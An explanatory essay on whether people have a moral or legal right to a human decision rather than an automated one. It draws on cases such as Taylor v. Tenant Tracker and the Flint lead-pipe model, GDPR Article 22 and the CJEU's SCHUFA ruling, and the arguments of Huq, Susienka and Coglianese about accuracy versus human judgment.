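# The Right to a Human Decision and More Accurate AI

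## What a right to a human decision would be

A right to a human decision is a claim to have a human, rather than a machine alone, make or remake a decision about you. The idea now matters in practice because governments and companies use machine learning, software that derives its rules from past data, to help decide who gets a loan, a job, a welfare payment or release on bail. Some laws already grant a version of the right, the best known being Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law, which gives people a right against certain decisions "based solely on automated processing". Whether a moral claim underlies the legal one is a separate question, as is whether that claim weakens once machines make fewer mistakes than the officials they replace.

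### Two cases

In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, collects several examples of public unease about machines making decisions. Two of the examples suggest opposite conclusions.

In one, an Arkansas woman named Catherine Taylor fails an automated background check for federal housing assistance, and the mistake is discovered only when one official looks into it. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas gave a milder account in Taylor's later lawsuit, *Taylor v. Tenant Tracker Inc* (2011). Taylor and her husband met a housing official in April 2010, and the housing authority ran a search through Tenant Tracker, a commercial records service. The report on Taylor listed convictions for child abuse, theft, forgery and drug possession that belonged to two other women with the same date of birth, one of them also called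 Catherine Taylor. The official, Wanda Taylor (no relation), doubted the entries under the name "Chantel", then noticed that the convicted Catherine Taylor had a tattoo on her left ankle. She checked the applicant's ankle and wrote "no tattoo" in the margin. The authority approved the application the same day. The family never received a voucher, but only because Taylor had since found work and the household's income no longer qualified. The district court dismissed Taylor's suit against Tenant Tracker, and the Eighth Circuit upheld the dismissal in *Taylor v. Tenant Tracker, Inc* (2013), holding that brief frustration over a wrong report was not actual damage.

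So no machine refused Taylor anything, but the case still serves Huq's purpose. If the authority had let the report settle the matter, an eligible family would have lost its chance of housing aid because of crimes that strangers committed. Tenant Tracker had even printed a warning on the report telling subscribers to confirm its accuracy against other identifying information, so the company was relying on someone like Wanda Taylor to check it.

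The other case comes from Flint, Michigan, where a change of water supply in 2014, without the right corrosion controls, set off a lead crisis. The city had to replace its lead pipes but did not know which houses had them. University of Michigan researchers helped build a model that estimated the chance of lead at each address from parcel data, years of construction and confirmed pipe materials in neighboring homes (Michigan Public, 2019). Alexis Madrigal's *How a Feel-Good AI Story Went Wrong in Flint* (Route Fifty, 2019) describes what happened next. In 2017, crews who generally followed the model inspected 8,833 homes and replaced the pipes at 6,228 of them, or 70 percent. In 2018 a new contractor, AECOM, set the model's predictions aside. Residents were asking Mayor Karen Weaver why a crew had dug at a neighbor's house and skipped theirs, and she told the firm to work in every ward and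 at every house on selected blocks. By mid-December the crews had checked 10,531 properties and found lead pipes at 1,567, or 15 percent.

The fall from 70 to 15 percent overstates what the model contributed. The 2017 crews had worked where lead was most concentrated, and the city turned out to have fewer lead pipes than early estimates suggested. A comparison of two wards in 2018 is better evidence that the model was right about where to look. Between January and August, crews investigated 1,220 homes in the Second Ward, an outlying area where lead was known to be scarce, and found lead at 46. In the Fifth Ward, where the model predicted lead at 80 percent of homes, they dug only 163 times and found lead 156 times.

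The 2018 program also hardly counts as human judgment in any rich sense, because nobody weighed each house on its merits. The city moved toward digging up everything, partly because officials expected residents to distrust a computer model. Thousands of families learned for certain that their pipes were copper, but Eric Schwartz, one of the model's designers, estimated in a court filing that 4,964 to 6,119 homes still had hazardous lines. Residents did not all agree, either. When the city appeared to be returning to the model in early 2019, Water Online (2019) quoted a resident, Arthur Woodson, who complained that officials "should've been using the model".

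Taylor's case makes the human official look like a basic safeguard. In Flint, however, moving away from the machine made families who still had lead pipes wait longer. People may have a claim to a human decision because humans catch what machines miss, in which case Flint counts against that claim. Or they may have it even where humans make more errors than machines, but that would need a different justification.

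### Decisions, errors and rights

Strictly speaking, people, not machines, made the decisions in both cases. A decision settles what happens to someone, while a recommendation is information that someone else uses to decide. Tenant Tracker gave information to a housing official, and the Flint model gave probabilities to people who planned excavations. A solely automated decision is a decision in an individual case that no human meaningfully considers before it takes effect. Human review means that a person reconsiders a decision after a machine has made it. In practice, an official who signs every output without reading it effectively turns the recommendation into a decision.

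Accuracy is how often decisions match the correct outcome, and a decider can miss that outcome in two ways. A wrongful refusal withholds something from a person who qualifies for it, as would have happened to Taylor. A wrongful penalty counts as the same kind of error. A wrongful grant gives something to a person who does not qualify, or releases a person whom the correct decision would have held. A single accuracy figure does not show how many errors are of each kind. For example, suppose that among the same 1,000 applicants, one system makes 80 wrongful refusals and 20 wrongful grants, and another makes 30 and 90. The first system is more accurate, with 100 errors against 120. But if a wrongful refusal does three times as much harm as a wrongful grant, the first system's weighted total is 260 (80 × 3 + 20) and the second's is 180 (30 × 3 + 90). Somebody has to choose that weight of three,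 because no dataset supplies it.

Errors can also be divided into bias and noise. Bias is systematic error in one direction, including error that falls more heavily on one group. Noise is unwanted variation between decisions on like cases, for example when an applicant's chances depend on which official handles the case. Human decisions show plenty of both. Huq cites a study of American asylum adjudication in which the relevant features of the case explained only about a third of outcomes, though that figure alone cannot separate noise from bias. A fixed program that receives the same inputs twice will normally return the same answer, which removes one source of noise. But if its training data are biased, the program will apply that bias consistently to everyone it sorts.

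Reasons for wanting a human decider can be instrumental or non-instrumental, and much of the later argument depends on this distinction. An instrumental reason appeals to better results, as when Wanda Taylor caught an error. A non-instrumental reason would hold even if the results were no better. For example, the philosopher Christine Susienka argues in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026) that handing high-stakes decisions to AI can degrade human dignity even when experts agree that the AI decided correctly.

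A right to a human decision could be legal or moral. Legislatures and courts create legal rights, while a moral right is a claim that people have whether or not any law backs it. Either can exist without the other. Susienka defends a moral right and leaves aside what current law entails. Huq starts from the law and finds that European and American lawmakers have been creating a legal right without a developed account of what justifies it.

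Rights differ in strength as well. An absolute right holds whatever the consequences, while a pro tanto right always has weight but can be outweighed by other considerations. Few people defend an absolute right to a human decision. In *The Right To Be Free From Automation*, Ziyaad Bhorat proposes a broader right that also covers work and knowing where content comes from, and calls it "qualified". Susienka claims a right only in "at least some high-stakes cases", which limits the right's scope but leaves open how strong it is in those cases.

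### Why the right is about timing

Article 22 applies to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Huq doubts that any such decisions exist, if "solely" means without human involvement.

People are involved in building a machine-learning system from the start. A designer chooses the type of model and, for a neural network (a model made of layers of simple connected units), the number of layers and how they connect. In supervised learning, the common method in which a program learns from labeled examples, people choose the categories into which the program will sort cases, such as "dangerous" and "not dangerous", and decide what counts as an instance of each. They also choose the training data, which usually record earlier human conduct. Arrest records, for instance, reflect where police officers went and whom they stopped, as well as who committed crimes. Once the system is running,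 staff adjust it, moderate its results and maintain its hardware.

Susienka, who disagrees with Huq about a great deal, makes the same observation. In her example, a bank may instruct the designers of a credit model to keep out risky borrowers even if that means turning away some safe ones. The model then produces wrongful refusals because a person at the bank chose, long before anyone applied, to risk those rather than wrongful grants.

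Huq wrote in 2020 that a purely machine decision was not yet possible, but said this might change. Google had already announced a project to build machine-learning systems that design others. As machines take over more of the engineering, it becomes harder to argue that engineers' labor makes a system's decisions partly human. The human choice of purpose is harder to remove, since a bank or a welfare agency still has to decide what it wants the system to do.

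A right to a decision with some human element would therefore be worthless, because nearly every decision would satisfy it. The housing authority could have truthfully told Taylor that a human programmer wrote the rule for matching names, but that would not have helped her. Huq therefore interprets the right as requiring a human either to exercise judgment after the machine has classified the particular person or to decide without the machine. The right can be an opt-out, where a human decides from the beginning, or an appeal to a human afterward. An applicant may have to go without the benefit during an appeal.

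Huq compares this with the lawyers' distinction between rules and standards. A rule, such as a speed limit, has its content before anyone acts, while a standard, such as a duty to drive with reasonable care, gets its content afterward, when a judge applies it to what a driver did. Someone who demands a human decision wants part of the judgment left until the facts of the case are known. But a judgment cannot be objectionable just because it is made in advance. Legal systems use rules all the time, and few people think a fixed voting age wrongs a seventeen-year-old whose maturity no official assessed.

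It is therefore not enough to complain that a machine decided and no human was involved. The claimant has to name something that only a human judging at that late point can supply. Otherwise, the demand is only what Huq calls "an aesthetic preference". A person could bring forward a fact missing from the data, such as the unmarked ankle in Taylor's case, or ask for an exception that the designers never foresaw. Someone may also need to take responsibility for applying the result to the particular applicant. Complaints about skewed training data or a badly chosen target instead concern human decisions taken earlier. They call for better design, and a human at the end of the process may or may not be able to repair the damage.

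The timing argument also leaves open how much a human brought in late must do. Huq asks whether the reviewer should reconsider the decision on its merits or only check that it followed the proper procedure. The difference would have been decisive for Taylor. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas found no evidence that the report was "technically inaccurate", because the other women had committed the crimes it listed. A reviewer who checked only that the search had run as designed could have let the report stand. Wanda Taylor helped because she asked whether the convictions belonged to the woman in front of her.

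### What greater accuracy does to the claim

*Against Moral Deference* (2026) quotes a question from Eisikovits and Feldman: if AI decisions became fairer than typical human ones, "would there be any residual discomfort with the technology?"

A purely instrumental case for a human decider should eventually fail. If the case is that humans make fewer mistakes, the same reasoning favors the machine once machines make fewer. In Taylor's case, however, the official worked from the machine's report and corrected it, so the choice was not simply between a human and a machine. A machine could make fewer errors than officials on average and still make some that an official would catch. The instrumental case for human involvement therefore holds as long as adding a human lowers the total number of errors, and it fails if officials change more right decisions to wrong ones than wrong ones to right.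 Whether officials reduce errors overall is an empirical question, and the answer may differ from one kind of decision to another.

A non-instrumental reason for a human decision does not lapse when AI becomes more accurate. *AI on the path to good decisions* (2026) argues that most objections to AI deciders rest on anthropocentric assumptions rather than on evidence about the quality of decisions. This is a good reply to people who simply presume that humans judge better, but it does not answer Susienka, who grants for the sake of argument that the machine gets the answer right.

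A claim like hers also becomes harder to defend as machines become more accurate. Suppose officials err in ten cases out of a hundred and a machine errs in five. Insisting on officials then leads to five additional errors in every hundred cases, and each wrongful refusal among them denies help to an applicant who should have received it. If the machine improves to one error in a hundred, insisting on officials leads to nine additional errors. The reason for wanting a human is as strong as before, but the reason for using the machine is now stronger, and a pro tanto right can be outweighed.

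People who write about the right have responded to this pressure in four ways. Huq rejects a general right to a human decision and argues that the law should encourage better machines rather than replace them with humans. He would give people an enforceable right to a well-calibrated machine decision, meaning one from a system that its makers have properly built and tested. Susienka and others who begin from respect for persons argue that a high-stakes decision requires a human who understands what the decision means for the particular person's life and takes responsibility for it. Defenders of democratic equality argue that citizens should face judges who could have been in their position, which a machine never could. Others think institutions owe people reasons and a hearing, with a real chance to contest the outcome, whether a human or a machine made the first decision.

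## What Article 22 and similar laws guarantee

The legal right to a human decision predates modern AI. France wrote an early version into its data protection law of January 6, 1978. Article 2 barred courts from basing a ruling that assessed someone's conduct even partly on an automated profile of that person. Administrative and private decisions that assessed conduct could draw on a profile, as long as it was not the only basis. Article 3 gave people the right to know and contest the information and reasoning behind automated results used against them.

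### From the French law to the GDPR

The rule reached the rest of Europe partly for commercial reasons. By 1990 the European Commission feared that differing national data laws would hinder the single market, according to *The European Union general data protection regulation* (Hoofnagle, van der Sloot and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2019). The Commission proposed a common Data Protection Directive that year, and negotiations lasted until it passed in 1995.

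The Commission's 1990 proposal included a version of the French rule. The Commission argued that people have an interest in taking part in decisions that matter to them, and that they lose this influence if a powerful institution decides based on their "data shadow" alone. In its amended proposal of 1992, the Commission also warned that human decision-makers may give a computer's output too much weight and abdicate responsibility, because the output has an "apparently objective and incontrovertible character".

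These reasons support different rules. The concern about influence supports a right to a hearing, though it is not obvious that only a human could provide one. The concern about abdication applies just as much when a human signs the decision but defers to the computer, like the official the Commission described in 1992. Yet the negotiated rule covered only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, which, read literally, excludes that official's decisions.

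Article 15 of the 1995 Directive gave people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that evaluated personal aspects such as creditworthiness, reliability or performance at work. It allowed exceptions for contracts and for decisions that a law authorized. Under the contract exception, a company needed no further safeguard if it had given the person what they asked for, so the right mattered mainly to applicants who were refused. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2020), in *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence*, reports that the provision was hardly used in practice.

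The GDPR replaced the Directive and has applied since May 25, 2018. Article 22 kept the core of the old rule, added an exception for explicit consent, and for the first time named human intervention as a safeguard. Hoofnagle and colleagues see a clear preference in the GDPR as a whole for keeping humans in the loop, at a time when governments and technology companies hoped to remove them.

### One loan refusal

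Suppose Elena applies on a bank's website for a €10,000 loan to replace her van, and a program refuses her within seconds. Zuiderveen Borgesius divides the main rule of Article 22 into four conditions: (1) a decision (2) based solely (3) on automated data processing (4) with legal or similarly significant effects. A ruling on a statutory pension has legal effects. The refusal of Elena's loan has no legal effect in the strict sense, because she had no legal entitlement to the money, but refusing credit is a standard example of a similarly significant effect.

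"Solely" is the hardest condition to apply. If a loan officer had read the program's recommendation, looked at Elena's file and then refused her, the bank could argue that Article 22 did not apply. To make evasion harder, the Article 29 Working Party, a body of national data protection regulators, wrote in guidelines revised in 2018 that an employee who routinely passes on the program's output does not count as human involvement. Under the guidelines, the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider the relevant data.

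No one at the bank looked at Elena's application, so all four conditions hold and the bank needs an exception. There are three.

The bank will probably say that the automated decision was necessary for entering into a contract. A bank has obvious reasons to want automation, but the need is less clear, since banks lent money for centuries without it. The Working Party accepted that routine human involvement can be impractical when there are very many applications, but it expected the organization to show that no less intrusive method would work as well.

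The bank could instead rely on Elena's explicit consent. It may not be enough that she ticked a box the website required before accepting her application, because under the GDPR, consent may not count as freely given if people must give it to get a service. Finally, EU or national law may authorize the decision, as it might for detecting tax fraud. Stricter conditions apply to all three exceptions when a decision uses sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnic origin.

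If the bank relies on contract or consent, it must let Elena obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. She phones, and an employee reopens the file. She explains that the default on her record concerns a debt she has since paid. The employee may then grant the loan or confirm the refusal.

Elena has received human review of a decision the program had already made, and she goes without the van while she argues with the bank. Article 22 does not specify how thoroughly the employee must reconsider the case or how much weight the program's score should carry. Her position may be weaker still under the third exception, which requires only that the authorizing law contain "suitable measures" to protect her and does not list human intervention among them. Article 22 prevents the program from deciding alone only where no exception applies.

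Now suppose the bank can prove that its program wrongly refuses 3 in every 100 creditworthy applicants, while its loan officers wrongly refuse 8. The steps above stay the same, because Article 22 covers the program but not the loan officers, however often either makes mistakes. The bank still needs an exception, and Elena can still ask for an employee, even though an employee is more likely to turn away someone like her. The result would be the same if the program wrongly refused 20 in 100. Other parts of the GDPR do address errors. It requires organizations to keep personal data accurate, and recital 71, part of its explanatory preamble, says they should minimize the risk of mistakes in profiling. A regulator might also consider the program's performance when judging whether automation was necessary.

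### A prohibition or an opt-out

Article 22 gives people "the right not to be subject to" certain decisions, and lawyers disagreed for years about whether that phrase creates an opt-out or a prohibition. Under an opt-out, Elena's bank may automate every refusal until a customer objects. Under a prohibition, the bank breaks the law by automating refusals unless an exception applies, even if no one complains.

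The legal scholar Luca Tosoni defended the opt-out reading in 2021. Article 22 is worded as a right, and it appears in a chapter of rights that people have to exercise for themselves. The Working Party instead read the article as a prohibition. The article's structure gives that reading some support, because an exception for people who have explicitly consented would be odd if people who said nothing could already be subjected to automated decisions. The practical argument for a prohibition is that applicants often do not know their refusal was automated, so a right that depends on their objecting would protect mainly the well informed.

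### What the Court of Justice decided

The Court of Justice of the European Union settled the point in *SCHUFA* (C-634/21) on December 7, 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will repay and sells the score to lenders. A lender turned down an applicant, OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. When OQ asked how the agency had reached the score, SCHUFA outlined its method but withheld the details as a trade secret. It also argued that the lenders made the decisions.

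The Court rejected that argument and held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led to refusal. The Court reasoned that if only the lender's act counted as a decision, there would be a gap in protection, because the lender would have to explain the score without having the information to do so, and the agency that had the information would not have to provide it. The Court also held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if the person affected does not invoke it.

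*SCHUFA* partly addresses the problem of the deferential official, which the Commission described in 1992. An organization can no longer escape Article 22 just by placing an employee between the score and the customer, at least when another company supplies the score and the employee nearly always follows it. The judgment sets no threshold for "nearly always", so a bank whose staff overrule the score in one case out of ten could argue that the ruling does not cover it.

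The second case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided on February 27, 2025, concerned the right to an explanation. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because an automated credit check cast doubt on the customer's ability to pay. The Court held that the customer could demand an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to the customer's data. Providing a complex formula does not meet this duty, though explaining how different data would have changed the result might. If the company claims the information is a trade secret, it must give that information to a regulator or court, which weighs both sides' interests.

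The Court tied this right to Article 22's safeguards, since people cannot usefully contest a decision whose grounds they do not know. The explanation may help Elena more than the phone call, because once she learns that the old default determined the outcome of her case, she knows what to challenge. Together, the two rulings extended the reach of Article 22 and strengthened the right to contest, but they did not turn human review into a right to have a human decide first.

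### The Digital Omnibus

On November 19, 2025, the European Commission proposed loosening the rule as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU data law (*Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2025). The proposal replaced the language of a right not to be subject to automated decisions with permission for organizations to make such decisions if they meet one of the three existing grounds. EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights groups, objected that this moved Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions.

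The change to the contract exception would probably matter more in practice. An automated decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it, so Elena's bank would no longer have to explain why its loan officers could not make the decision.

EU governments, which negotiate through the Council, resisted the first of these changes. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), the Council's first compromise text appeared to remove the changes to Article 22's structure. Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR* reported that by late May, recital 38 of the draft again described a right not to be subject to automated processing, except under specific conditions.

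The looser contract test seems to have lasted longer. Recital 38 in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a draft negotiating mandate of June 22, appears to keep the Commission's point that an organization may automate a decision even if a human could also have made it. Recitals explain a law and do not create rules on their own, but EU judges sometimes use them to interpret unclear provisions, and the word "necessary" is unclear. The recital could therefore make it easier for a bank to rely on the contract exception even if the Council leaves the wording of Article 22 alone.

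Ambassadors of the member states agreed on a final mandate on October 21, 2026, two weeks after an earlier attempt had failed. The June draft is therefore good evidence of the Council's direction, but not of its final position. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* notes that negotiations cannot start until the European Parliament has its own position. Rijo's *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (2026) reported on October 25 that Parliament had not adopted one and that the file had drawn more than 1,000 amendments. The best indication of Parliament's eventual position is a joint draft report that its civil liberties and industry committees published in June. According to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026), the report largely preserved safeguards on automated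 decisions that an earlier civil liberties draft had proposed. Meanwhile, Article 22 remains in force in its 2016 wording.

### The United Kingdom

Britain kept the GDPR in domestic law after leaving the EU and then went further than the Commission has proposed. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, and the change took effect in February 2026.

The new law generally permits significant decisions based solely on automated processing. Only decisions that rely on sensitive data still have to fit the contract, consent or legal authorization exceptions. Organizations must tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and ministers may make regulations about what counts as meaningful.

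A British Elena would make the same phone call to her bank as before, but she could no longer argue that the bank should not have automated the refusal. British law has dropped the prohibition on such decisions and kept the review, which is all that most customers of an EU bank would have received anyway.

### The United States

No general federal law gives Americans a right to a human decision. Two older consumer statutes give them other rights, but neither entitles an applicant to have a human decide. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to state the specific reasons for a refusal. The Fair Credit Reporting Act lets people dispute errors in their files, and Catherine Taylor sued Tenant Tracker under it after other women's convictions came up in her application for housing.

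The best-known court ruling is *State v. Loomis*, from the Wisconsin Supreme Court in 2016. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His presentence report included high-risk scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk that a defendant will offend again. The trial judge mentioned the scores when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that this denied him due process because the company kept its method secret, so he could not test the score's accuracy, and because the score described groups of similar offenders when he was entitled to an individual sentence. He also objected to the program's use of his sex.

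The court upheld the sentence. It reasoned that Loomis could check the answers and public records used to produce the score, and that the trial judge had said the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS. But it ruled that judges may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and must give independent reasons for the sentence. It also required presentence reports to carry a written warning about the program's weaknesses, including doubts about how it classifies minority offenders.

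*Loomis* thus requires that a human nominally make the decision, and relies largely on that human to report whether the machine's assessment affected it. A judge who has read "high risk" cannot easily know what sentence they would have chosen otherwise. French legislators avoided this difficulty in 1978 by keeping profiles out of such judgments altogether, which also excluded whatever useful information the profiles contained.

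California has come closest to the European model. In 2025, its privacy agency completed rules for technology that replaces or substantially replaces human judgment in decisions about matters such as housing, jobs, lending and health care. Businesses must tell people before using the technology and let them opt out, but they don't have to offer the opt-out if people can appeal to a human reviewer with the power to overturn the decision. Businesses that already use such technology have until January 1, 2027 to comply.

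California's rules contain another exception, for certain hiring and admissions decisions, which is unusual because it depends on how well the technology performs. An employer need not offer an opt-out if it uses the technology only to assess how well applicants would do the job, and the technology works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. Applicants can therefore lose their claim to a human decision if the technology works well enough, even if it works no better than a recruiter.

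Colorado passed a broader AI law in 2024. People who received an adverse decision in areas such as employment, credit or housing would have been entitled to a statement of reasons, a chance to correct wrong data and an appeal, with human review "if technically feasible". Before the law took effect, legislators postponed it to June 30, 2026, then replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower statute, SB 26-189, which is due to apply from January 1, 2027. The replacement keeps a route to human review after an adverse decision.

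### A new human right?

Yuval Shany, an international lawyer at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem and a former chair of the UN Human Rights Committee, thinks these laws may be a first step toward an international right to a human decision. In *The Case for a New Right to a Human Decision Under International Human Rights Law* (2023), he argues that international law should recognize it as a separate right. Existing rights already cover many of the harms that automated decisions can do, such as discrimination or an unfair trial, but they do not directly address the objection to having a machine make the decision at all.

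Several existing texts offer material to build on. Convention 108, the Council of Europe's data protection treaty, gained a provision on automated decisions when it was revised in 2018. UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics advises against handing life-and-death decisions to machines. The White House's nonbinding *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022) called for human alternatives and fallback. The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems. It also warns of "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, which the European Commission had described in 1992.

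Lawmakers' reasons for these rules vary more than the rules themselves. The French law of 1978 began by declaring that computing must not harm human identity or human rights, which is close to an appeal to dignity. In 1990 the Commission cited influence over decisions, and in 1992 it cited officials' responsibility. Recital 71 of the GDPR is largely about inaccuracy and discrimination. More accurate machines would address concerns about error, but not those about dignity or influence. Legislators never had to choose among these reasons, because when they wrote the rules few people expected a machine to judge better than an official.

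That history makes it hard to say that states already accept the right. Customary international law, which binds states without a treaty, requires a general practice that states follow because they believe the law demands it. The practice so far is mostly European, and much of the rest is advisory. Britain, which had the stronger version, has just weakened it. Even the revised Convention 108 restricts automated decisions only when they are made without taking the person's views into account, so it arguably protects a right to be heard more than a right to a human decision. Shany has a better case for a narrower right. Lawmakers in Brussels, London, Sacramento and Denver disagree about when a machine may decide first, but all have provided a way to reach a human afterward, at least for some important decisions.

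## The view that people are owed the more accurate decision

A family that qualifies for housing aid needs the authority to recognize that it qualifies. Huq and several other legal scholars think this is roughly what the authority owes the family. If officials err more often than a machine, anyone who defends human decisions has to justify the extra refusals to the families who would have received aid if the machine had decided.

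Delay makes the argument stronger. In *AI and Civil Justice* (2026), Lord Briggs, a justice of the UK Supreme Court, predicts a "tsunami" of small and medium-sized claims because people without lawyers can now use AI to draft a claim in seconds. Judges take far longer to read and decide each one, and he doubts that taxpayers will fund enough extra judges. A right to a human judge could mean a long wait, and a tenant trying to recover a deposit may lose more from the wait than from a slightly higher risk of error by an AI judge.

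### Huq's four grounds

In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq considers four possible grounds for the right: accuracy across the population, the interests of the person judged, the character of the state's action, and the effects on other people. He finds that none supports a general right. On personal interests, he argues partly that a hurried official can humiliate people too, and on the character of state action, partly that governments often act without giving reasons.

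Huq's discussion of accuracy starts from American constitutional law. The Supreme Court has said that due process exists to reduce mistaken decisions, but it judges a procedure by whether it keeps errors across all cases to an acceptable level. It has even left open whether a convicted prisoner has a constitutional claim simply because they are innocent. If accuracy is a property of the whole system, the choice between a human and a machine should depend on which makes fewer errors overall. Huq thinks machines will often make fewer where both can do the same task, so a concern for accuracy may even count against a right to a human decision.

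He also thinks that legal rights should push institutions to improve. A right that replaces machines with officials removes a reason to build better machines, and such a right would make sense only if machine errors were harder to correct than human ones. Machine errors may well be easier to find, since an auditor can run a program on thousands of test cases but cannot test a loan officer that way. But the auditor needs access to the program, which companies such as SCHUFA have resisted giving.

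A common objection is that machines distribute their errors unfairly. Suppose a tool predicts which defendants will reoffend in two groups of 1,000. In group A, 500 people would reoffend, and in group B, 200 would. In both groups, the tool flags 80 percent of those who would reoffend and wrongly flags 20 percent of those who would not. It therefore flags 500 people in group A, of whom 100 would not reoffend, and 320 in group B, of whom 160 would not. This means a flag is wrong 20 percent of the time in group A and 50 percent of the time in group B. If the designers equalize those two figures, the groups will differ in the share of non-reoffenders flagged or the share of reoffenders missed, unless both groups reoffend at the same rate or the tool makes no mistakes.

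Huq replies that returning to more error-prone humans does not solve the problem. Suppose judges also catch 80 percent of reoffenders but wrongly flag 30 percent of harmless defendants. Their flags are wrong 27 percent of the time in group A and 60 percent in group B, so the gap remains, and the judges wrongly flag 130 more people than the machine does. But this reply depends on human errors falling about as unevenly as the machine's. If they fell more evenly, a society could reasonably accept some loss of accuracy to reduce the inequality.

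### Effects on other people

A right to a human decision might also benefit people other than the one who uses it. Officials are slow and expensive, which limits how often a government can use its powers, and automation weakens that limit. In Huq's example of armed drones, a military may fire less often if a human has to take part in each decision to fire.

Something similar may have happened in Michigan, in a case Huq describes in the Psyche essay *When a machine does you wrong, what should you do*. In October 2013 the state began using MiDAS, a computer system that flagged unemployment claims as fraudulent. Michigan law imposes large penalties for this fraud, and the agency's revenue rose from $3 million to $69 million. An investigation found that about 85 percent of the 40,195 claims MiDAS flagged were not fraudulent. The agency probably could not have made so many accusations if an official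 had needed to examine each one. But requiring an official would also delay benefit payments, so Huq concludes that the value of the delay depends on what the government is doing.

Another argument for requiring human judgment is that it might keep officials from trusting machines too much. Huq replied in 2020 that there was not yet strong evidence of automation bias in machine learning. He also thought frequent audits would be a more dependable check than complaints from individuals who chose to make them.

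Machine learning may also widen the gap in power between ordinary people and organizations that hold large amounts of data. Huq shares this concern but doubts that an individual right would do much about it. American suspects have had extensive procedural rights for half a century, but the state has often found other ways to get what it wanted. Internet users have privacy rights, but many give their data away for small rewards. He thinks breaking up the concentrations of power would be more direct.

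The last argument is about how law develops. A program trained on labeled examples needs a fully specified goal, whereas judges can work out the meaning of a legal standard over many cases. That discretion also gives them some power to correct legislators. Huq accepts that this could justify keeping humans in particular institutions, but he thinks such a public benefit is a poor basis for an individual right.

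Huq may dismiss that possibility too quickly. Some rights exist largely for the benefit of others, such as a journalist's legal protection for confidential sources, which mainly serves readers. A right to a human decision could work the same way if enough people used it and this restrained the state. Huq's stronger point is that he sees no evidence that it would restrain the state.

### The right to a well-calibrated machine decision

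Huq proposes a right to a well-calibrated machine decision in place of a right to a human one. In statistics, a tool is calibrated if its scores match results, so that about 30 percent of the people it rates at a 30 percent risk go on to do what it predicts. Huq uses the term more broadly, to mean at a minimum that the tool must not rely on flawed training data and must meet common industry standards of performance. It should also comply with norms of due process, privacy and equality, though he says more work is needed to spell out what that requires.

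This right would entitle Elena, the borrower whose bank's program refused her a loan, to a program that someone had checked for avoidable errors and for errors concentrated on vulnerable groups, but it would not let her reach an employee. In the Psyche essay, Huq adds that designers should have to justify their choices in light of the best available technology. This is stricter than requiring them to match common industry performance, because every lender might be using an equally poor program.

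It is less clear whether Elena could enforce the right herself. Huq's 2020 article calls it justiciable, meaning that a court could enforce it. His companion article, *Constitutional Rights in the Machine-Learning State*, recommends regulation in advance combined with aggregate litigation, in which many people sue together. The Psyche essay favors a mandatory audit or an ombudsman over individual lawsuits. If only an auditor can act, Elena's right resembles an airline passenger's interest in aircraft inspections, which protect her but give her no claim she can bring. Group lawsuits would give her a larger role. *Artificial Intelligence and Aggregate Litigation* (2026) argues that replacing many human decision-makers with one algorithm creates failures common to many people, which makes such suits easier, but that AI that treats each person differently makes them harder.

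Huq prefers this arrangement because he thinks individual appeals can make a system less fair. In 2020 the International Baccalaureate canceled its final exams and estimated grades for 175,000 students, partly from their schools' past results. Suppose the estimates favored wealthy schools, as critics alleged of a similar scheme for British A-levels. Wealthier families would be better able to appeal, even against correct low grades, and reviewers would mistakenly raise some of them. Few students would appeal a grade that was too high. The appeals could therefore add errors without removing the original bias, whereas an audit could correct the formula for everyone.

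Huq also says that adding human review to an algorithm tends to produce more mistakes, a finding he traces to the psychologist Paul Meehl's work in 1954. His own Michigan example suggests otherwise. About 44 percent of fraud findings were false when officials worked with MiDAS, compared with 85 percent when the algorithm worked alone. Neither rate is acceptable, and the officials may have handled different kinds of claims. But if the figures are comparable, human involvement would have spared many people a false accusation while the state looked for something better. A flawed machine is a reason to build a better one, but until a better one exists, accuracy is a reason to use whichever available process makes fewer errors.

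### Judging deciders by their results

Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, endorses Huq's analysis in *A Right to a Better Decision*, an essay for The Regulatory Review, and derives from it a right to better decisions, whether humans or machines make them. He treats human judgment as another kind of algorithm, with its own failure rate. In *Algorithm v. Algorithm*, Coglianese and Lai (2022) advise officials to ask, case by case, whether a machine would demonstrably improve on current practice.

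Coglianese's right to the better decision would cover more cases than Huq's right, which applies only once someone has chosen to use a machine. If a bank's loan officers wrongly refused more applicants than its program did, Coglianese's right, taken literally, would let Elena object to being judged by a loan officer. He expects that people may eventually claim a right to machine decisions in some cases.

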